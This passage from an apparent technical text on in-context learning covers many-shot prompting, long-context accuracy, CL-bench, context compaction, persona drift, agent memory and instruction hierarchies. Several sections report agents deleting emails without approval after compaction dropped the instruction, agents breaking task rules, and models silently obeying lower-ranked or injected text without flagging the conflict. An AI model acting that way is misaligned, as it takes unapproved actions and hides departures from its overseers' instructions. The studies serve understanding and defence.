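Wang, Tse and Zhu found that even small models can learn from consistently swapped labels. This seems to contradict Krishna Kumar's conclusion, mainly because the two studies describe similar results differently. Every model Wang, Tse and Zhu tested improved with up to 32 swapped-label demonstrations, but they measured improvement from the score without demonstrations. A model that normally gives the true labels starts far below chance when its answers are scored against the swapped ones, so it can improve a lot and still be unreliable.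 By the same measure, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 43 points on SST-2 in Krishna Kumar's test.

Size is probably part of the explanation, but the evidence is patchy. Wei and colleagues found that only very large models could follow flipped labels, yet the smallest Gemma model in the table followed them more often than the 4-billion-parameter one. The table is also a poor guide to how the leading models of 2026 would behave, because they are far larger than any model in it.

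The prompts may also have made the task harder than necessary. Krishna Kumar's prompts began with an ordinary instruction to classify a review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which conflicts with the demonstrations that follow. A sentence explaining the swap might have worked better, but the experiment did not include one.

For tasks that need unusual labels, Krishna Kumar recommends fine-tuning or a different way of choosing the output tokens. It is often simpler to avoid labels whose usual meanings conflict with the task. The models that Gao and Gao studied learned from demonstrations to distinguish sentences labelled "foo" and "bar", words with no established meanings to overcome. An operator who wants positive reviews labelled NEG could use invented labels like these in the prompt and have an ordinary program translate them afterwards.

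## Learning from long and unfamiliar contexts

Eight demonstrations were too few to make most models follow flipped labels reliably, but a modern context window can hold thousands of short demonstrations or a whole manual. Extra demonstrations keep helping when the task is to sort text into categories. On many other tasks the gains stop early, and a very long prompt can make a model less accurate than a short one. Learning new rules from a document is harder still. On one such test, GPT-5.1 met about three quarters of the individual requirements but met every requirement in fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

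### Hundreds of demonstrations

Many-shot prompting, which puts dozens to thousands of demonstrations in the prompt, became practical as context windows grew. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tried it with Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that extra demonstrations generally helped, including on tasks other than classification. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reported gains that continued past 2,000 demonstrations. The prompted models sometimes did better than models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset.

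The benefit depends on the task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 21 tasks, with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens:

| Task | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Classification | Steady improvement |
| Summarising news | Improvement that gradually slows |
| Translation | Little gain |
| Mathematics | Gains only for strong models, and only if the demonstrations include worked solutions |
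| Science questions and symbolic puzzles | No consistent trend |

One reason for the steady gains in classification is the large number of labels. One dataset in these tests sorts users' requests into 150 categories, so a prompt with eight demonstrations covers at most eight of them. Each demonstration takes about nine tokens, so the longest prompt could hold about 7,000.

To find out how models use so many examples, Zou and colleagues removed the tenth of the demonstrations that most resembled the question and measured the score. Then they put those back, removed the tenth that least resembled it and measured again. They averaged the ratio of the two scores over seven prompt lengths $l$:

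$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l}\frac{\text{score without the least similar}}{\text{score without the most similar}}$$

The ratio is a model's score without the least similar demonstrations divided by its score without the most similar ones, so scores of 75% and 60% give a ratio of 1.25. It was high for classification and close to 1 for almost everything else, so the models seem to have classified largely by finding a similar example and reusing its label. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* also suggests this. Its models did nearly as well when each demonstration could draw only on its neighbours, while the new question could draw on the whole prompt. This restriction should have lowered their scores more if they had been building up a general rule from one example to the next.

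Models handled long prompts better when they could solve a task by looking up a similar example than when they had to draw on all the examples. On the lookup tasks, most models improved up to 16,000 tokens, and the best still did well at 64,000. On the tasks that required all the examples, many got worse starting at 16,000 tokens, and every model lost accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000.

Newer models can learn more from worked solutions if they reason before answering. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's accuracy in geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 worked solutions to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy with the same 128 solutions was 65.8%. In models without a reasoning stage, accuracy changed erratically as solutions were added, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 sometimes became less accurate.

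If a model already does a task well, more demonstrations may add nothing. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports no improvement on tests of mathematics and science when the number of demonstrations rose from a few to several hundred, and answers in the wrong format became more common. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), every model improved at first and then declined, sharply so beyond 900 examples. Three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Instruction following levelled off much sooner, after 10 to 30 demonstrations.

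### Longer inputs and lower accuracy

In tests of five models on four tasks, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell with length even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and the researchers had removed all distractions. Shortening the input reduced the loss. Failure to find the relevant passage therefore cannot fully explain the decline. A common test of long contexts measures only this kind of failure, by hiding one statement in a long document and asking for it.

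Lengthening a prompt can reduce accuracy even when the added material is good. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) progressively lengthened a high-quality prompt in two ways. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of the original prompt, and finally below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. Caching reduces the computation needed to reuse a long prompt, but it does not prevent this decline.

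Even a model that finds the right passage may not act on it. Suppose a prompt contains an old account book and an archive's style guide, and the guide requires a page number with every price from before 1800. The model may well quote the rule if asked what the guide requires for old prices. But a user who asks what a loaf cost in Ludlow in 1794 won't mention the guide, so the model has to find the price, notice that the rule applies and follow it.

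### A test with invented rules

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether models can learn new material from their context and apply it. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the material, made some by altering real facts, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources, so that pretraining would help little. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000.

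| Kind of context | Example | Tasks solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The laws and past cases of an invented country | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 23.8% |
| Data and simulations | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 18.1% |

Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, about 17 on average, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, while the newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. The models needed the contexts to solve the tasks. *ContextGuard* (2026) cites a check in which GPT-5.1 tried 1,000 of the tasks without them and solved 0.9%.

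In one task, the context is the software documentation of a fictional drone delivery company, and the model has to turn an operator's requests into commands using only the functions listed there. The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called force_launch_override(), which does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it and proposed a safer procedure. But the procedure left out the request for airspace clearance that the documentation requires, and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The answer met two of the four requirements.

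This mixture of success and failure was typical. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misapplied something and 35.3% broke a formatting rule, and many had more than one of these faults. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Scores also fell as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. This is weaker evidence about length than the experiments with padded prompts, because longer manuals may come with harder tasks. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test from April with 405 tasks about group chats, personal notes and activity logs, found no consistent decline with length when models reasoned first. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score at 19.3%, solved 23.1% of the tasks with contexts of more than 32,000 tokens.

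Dou and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how a careful reader with the same documents would score. The models they tested are also no longer the strongest. Later work on CL-bench has tried better procedures with much the same models. In April, *From Context to Skills* (2026) tested a method that turns each context into a set of skills for the model to use, and in July another procedure raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%. Models released in the second half of 2026 may do considerably better.

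### Most requirements met, few tasks solved

The July result comes from *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). They first tried twelve existing methods on GPT-5.1, including searching the context and having the model criticise its own answers. None improved on a plain prompt by as much as one percentage point, which suggested that access to the right passages was not the main difficulty.

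With the plain prompt, GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one requirement, and 75.3% of those misses concerned local rules rather than facts. A local rule governs the form of an answer or the steps it must include. In one example, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events, and the context requires the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" for a skipped event number. A model that spots the gap but describes it in its own words fails. About three quarters of such rules could not be guessed from the user's question, but nearly all could be traced to the context.

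Zhong and colleagues conclude that learning these rules is a key bottleneck, but their figures suggest that this is largely because more requirements concerned rules than facts. Rules made up 55.4% of all requirements and facts 22.6%, with the rest too ambiguous to classify. GPT-5.1 met 76.7% of the requirements about local rules and 73.4% of those about facts, so individual rules were no harder than facts. When a model missed only one requirement, however, that requirement was disproportionately likely to be about a rule.

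Their remedy has four steps:

1. The model reads the task and the context, and lists the rules that an acceptable answer must follow.
2. It writes an answer with this list in view.
3. A further call checks the answer against each rule on the list.
4. A last call repairs whatever the check found wrong.

The model never sees the requirements used for marking. To find out which steps mattered, they also tested incomplete and altered versions:

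| Procedure | Tasks solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22.6% |
| General self-criticism, with no list of rules | 22.7% |
| List the rules, then answer | 26.1% |
| All four steps | 28.1% |
| All four steps, but with the list written after the answer | 23.7% |
| All four steps, with the list from a different task | 22.0% |

Most of the gain comes from listing the rules first, and the list has to fit the task. The full procedure also included demonstrations, which were examples of good lists from other tasks. These helped a little, and without them the procedure solved 26.7%. The four steps also raised Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3% and Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%. They take four calls to the model instead of one.

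### Whether all-or-nothing scoring is fair

The same answers score 76.0% by the share of requirements met but only 22.6% by the share of tasks with every requirement met, so the choice of measure changes how much a model appears to learn from its context. If a model met each of 17 requirements with a probability of 0.76, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only $0.76^{17} \approx 1\%$ of the time. The real figure is much higher because misses cluster in the harder tasks. On the same assumption of independence, a model would have to meet 96% of requirements to solve half of the tasks, and 99.4% to solve nine tenths of them.

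So the strict score exaggerates how little models take in. GPT-5.4 passed about 77% of the tasks in *CL-bench Life* when it had to meet at least 60% of the requirements, but only 19% when it had to meet all of them. The ranking of the models stayed much the same.

Strict scoring also magnifies marking errors. GPT-5.1 marked the answers in both tests, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts in each test found it more than 90% accurate. If a marker wrongly rejected 1% of the requirements that answers had met, a perfect answer to a task with 17 requirements would fail about 16% of the time.

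The value of partial success depends on which requirement the model missed. A report with one heading out of place is still useful, but a flight without airspace clearance is illegal even if the plan meets every other requirement. For someone who relies on a prompt to govern a model's behaviour, the strict score is often closer to what matters. The average is a poor measure of whether the model follows the one rule it must never break, and an otherwise competent answer can make a missed rule hard to notice. An operator who saw Gemini refuse the dangerous override might reasonably have trusted the rest of the plan.

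Asking a model to list its rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them. GPT-5.1's own list covered 83% of the requirements it still missed after all four steps. A single successful trial is not a much better test. When *CL-bench Life* repeated 50 tasks several times, the share that models solved on every attempt dropped sharply, even for GPT-5.4.

Neither test measured whether a few demonstrations keep their effect in a long prompt. Someone who puts the four quiz questions in front of a 60,000-token archive would have to test the combination, because questions that work alone may not work there. The results do support keeping the context short and having the model list the applicable rules before it answers. An ordinary program can enforce rules that are easy to check, for instance by rejecting any flight plan that lacks the airspace request.

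## How long a prompted change lasts, and who can alter it

Deleting the demonstrations undoes a prompted change, whether an operator deletes them deliberately or a program does so while trimming an old conversation. Later text can also weaken the change while every demonstration is still in place. How far an operator can rely on the change depends on its persistence, meaning whether it holds over many turns and from one session to the next, and on authority, meaning whose text the model follows when texts in the context conflict.

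### When a program shortens the context

When a conversation outgrows the context window, some of its text has to be removed. The simplest programs drop the oldest turns, which usually include the demonstrations. Agents, models that work through long tasks by calling software tools, more often use compaction. Near the limit, the program has the model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary.

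In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

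In a broader test with contexts of about 100,000 tokens, the methods the researchers compared preserved only 17% of such instructions on average. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none. Summaries of shorter contexts did better, and in one setting about 90% of instructions survived at 10,000 tokens. Most of the summarising models were open-weight, and the researchers had assembled many of the contexts from unrelated conversations, which may have made an early instruction look irrelevant.

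Stronger agents working on real tasks also lose instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original. The first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although they had been explicitly told to include lasting constraints. Some agents broke the rules, but they started doing so before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why.

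Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover many of the requirements about what to build from its own files. Demonstrations of how to behave are more like the other two kinds of instruction, although neither study tested demonstrations.

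Two precautions help instructions and demonstrations survive compaction. The first is to put them in the system prompt. The software that Salle and colleagues used restores the system prompt after each compaction, so demonstrations placed there would survive, but the three rules lacked this protection because they were in the user's first message. The second is to extract standing instructions in a separate step and attach them to the summary unchanged. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of the instructions this way.

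### When later conversation outweighs the prompt

A prompt can also lose influence while it is still in the context, which researchers call drift. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns in which users set constraints such as "All responses must be snarky". Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell on average by 26% with one constraint from the start, 38% with three from the start, and 63% when users added constraints one at a time. Most of the models were open-weight. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with one constraint, 25% with three and 40% when users added them one at a time. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, so the models could still follow instructions late in a conversation.

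Personas fade in a similar way. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models assigned a character gradually returned towards their default behaviour over a conversation, even when the conversation filled only a small part of the context window. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off, and that reminders lowered the level at which it settled.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared several kinds of reminder. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, while judges rated 18 symptoms after every fourth turn. No method stopped the drift, but repeating the full persona prompt reduced its rate by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder by 22–27%. In the most effective method, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a specific correction,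 which reduced the rate by 87%. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the corrections targeted the same ratings that measured success.

One proposed reason that prompted changes fade is that the prompt's share of attention shrinks as the context grows. If an attention head scored every token equally, 100 tokens of demonstrations would get half of its attention in a context of 200 tokens and 1% in a context of 10,000. Real heads are more selective, but experiments with very small models support the idea. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B was instructed to answer only in French, and 31% of its long answers were entirely in French. Artificially increasing attention to the system prompt raised this to 94%.

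The Bayesian account of in-context learning suggests another cause, because the model's own answers also become evidence. In the invented quiz, after the lines about Whitby and Ludlow, the model has a 71% chance of answering "I don't know" to an obscure question. If it bluffs once and the bluff stays in the context, the chance falls to 53%, and after a second bluff to 28%. Each "I don't know" raises the chance. For an ideal Bayesian predictor these effects cancel out on average, which is the martingale property again. Such lapses could explain why some conversations go wrong, but an average decline needs a further cause, such as what users write or how real models differ from the ideal.

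Behaviour trained into the weights can also drift. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep the manner they learn in training, such as saying that they have no preferences. After part of a long coding session, a model asked for its favourite programming language might choose Python. Of 23 models, 17 moved away from their trained manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the same models after meaningless filler of equal length. The shift appeared early and compaction did not reliably reverse it, but one short exchange restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked the internal vectors of three open-weight models, found little drift in coding and more in conversations about therapy and philosophy. The difference may be because it used ordinary conversations rather than sessions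 with thousands of agent steps.

### Notes that outlast a session

A new session starts with an empty context, so a prompted change carries over only if a program puts the text back. A program can do this with a memory file. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two kinds of memory, instructions that people write and notes that Claude writes about corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session, and people can read and edit them like any prompt.

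A memory file preserves the text but does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration". It recommends keeping each under 200 lines and using an ordinary program instead when an action must be blocked. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that coding agents generally followed such files, but that the files raised the cost without significantly changing how many tasks the agents completed.

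Notes that a model writes are riskier, especially if it keeps rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. With these notes in its context, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When it wrote the notes in one pass over all the solutions, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

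The same pattern appeared when agents had full control of their own notes over 400 steps:

| Model | No notes | Best score with notes | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Keeping raw records of past attempts and putting them in the context, in effect as demonstrations, worked about as well as methods that extract lessons from those attempts.

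Agents can be misled by their notes or ignore correct ones. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had reliably solved without notes. In 52% of them, the agent failed because it followed a note, most often one that was wrong. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that the agent ignored the correct value in 25 of the 55 cases where the program had retrieved it.

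### Plain context against memory systems

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience, using six series of related problems. (It is separate from CL-bench, the test with invented rules.) In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and earns more for using fewer queries. An agent that remembers what the names mean should need fewer queries as it goes, until the database changes halfway through and some of what it remembers becomes wrong.

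To separate learning from general ability, the researchers also ran each system with its memory wiped before every problem. If $r_{\text{with}}$ and $r_{\text{without}}$ are its average rewards with and without memory, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%. The reward column below uses a similar formula, but compares every system with GPT-5.4 without memory.

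| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes the model keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Whole history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
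| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes the model keeps | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. It had the highest reward for both models, but with GPT-5.4 its gain was practically equal to Mem0's, and their margins of error overlap widely. Plain context also did worst of all with another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, where its gain was 6.2%. The series are also short, most with tens of problems each. An agent that works for months would eventually run out of room for its whole history and need to select from it or compress it.

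### Whose text the model follows

An operator's demonstrations, a user's request, a retrieved document and a saved note all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message begins and who sent it, but the markers are tokens too, and attention can draw on everything in the sequence. The architecture does not make the operator's text binding, so the model has to learn from training which source to follow when they conflict. Hostile text in the context can undo prompted behaviour.

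Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt usually ranks above the user and the user above the output of tools. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow lower-ranked requests that are compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict. The 2026 paper adds pairs of training examples in which two instructions swap places between the system and the user, so that a model cannot succeed by preferring one instruction for its content. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to work out, before answering, whether a user's request conflicts with the system prompt.

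Such training has had uneven results. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,000 conflicts. The higher-ranked source prevailed in 32.9% to 97.8% of conflicts, depending on the configuration. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over text from tools only 69.6% of the time. Stronger wording in the system prompt helped some models. In earlier tests summarised in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), merely stating the ranking in the prompt had made little difference.

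A message's position can matter more than the authority of its sender. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions, such as different ways of capitalising the same field name. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72–95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23–63% of the time. Every Qwen model followed later messages in most conflicts with an operator's instruction at the start. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which had been trained on the instruction hierarchy, usually followed the operator when they followed either instruction.

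In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, models followed the operator's instruction 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the real system message than when it was in user text labelled as coming from the operator. At most 2.92% of their answers mentioned the conflict or hedged, so an operator who saw only the answers would rarely learn that the model had followed a different instruction.

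Demonstrations could work better or worse than the instructions used in these tests. The way a prompt presents text can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues found that the same harmful answers affected one Gemini model far more when presented as demonstrations than as documents. None of these studies measured how often a model follows four worked examples from an operator when a user asks for a confident guess instead.

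### Training the prompt into the weights

Context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes a prompted change last without the prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the prompt in its context, and its weights stay fixed. Another copy, the student, receives only the question, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the teacher's.

The mismatch between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

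$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the student's, the loss averages this divergence over the tokens of many answers $y$. In notation adapted from *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), it is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid D,x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

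where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$.

Suppose that for the question about the inn sign, the prompted teacher has an 80% chance of answering "I don't know" and a 20% chance of giving a name. The student starts at 10% and 90%. Treating each answer as a single token, the divergence is $0.8\ln 8 + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.9) \approx 1.36$. It falls to 0.09 once the student's chance of answering "I don't know" reaches 60%. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for both answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would use one fixed answer as the target.

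In the original, off-policy form, the teacher writes the answers $y$, so the student trains only on text that the teacher would produce and may not learn how to continue after its own mistakes. In the on-policy form, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies the probabilities for each next token. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines on-policy training with the reverse divergence, which swaps $p$ and $q$. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss.

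Ye and colleagues distilled both optimised system prompts and lessons that models had drawn from their own earlier solutions. On mathematics, text games and specialist tasks, the on-policy method was more accurate than the alternatives they tried and did less damage to abilities outside the training data. A small student model could also learn from a larger teacher model's experience. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by training on inferences that a model had made in context, but Dherin and colleagues found that a single fixed weight update could imitate a prompt only approximately on new questions.

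After distillation, the behaviour no longer takes up space in the context and cannot be lost when the context is summarised. But the operator gives up most of the prompt's advantages. Distillation needs gradients, and it copies all the prompt's effects on the training questions, including unwanted ones. If the four demonstrations make the teacher less confident about the capital of Australia, the student learns to be less confident too. Because distillation changes the weights, it can also have the side effects of a parameter update.

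The prompt remains a readable record of what the operator intended, but the distilled model doesn't use it, so correcting the line about the Ludlow loaf has no effect on the model. The operator can undo the whole change by going back to the old weights, but removing one demonstration's effect while keeping the rest means distilling again from the edited prompt.
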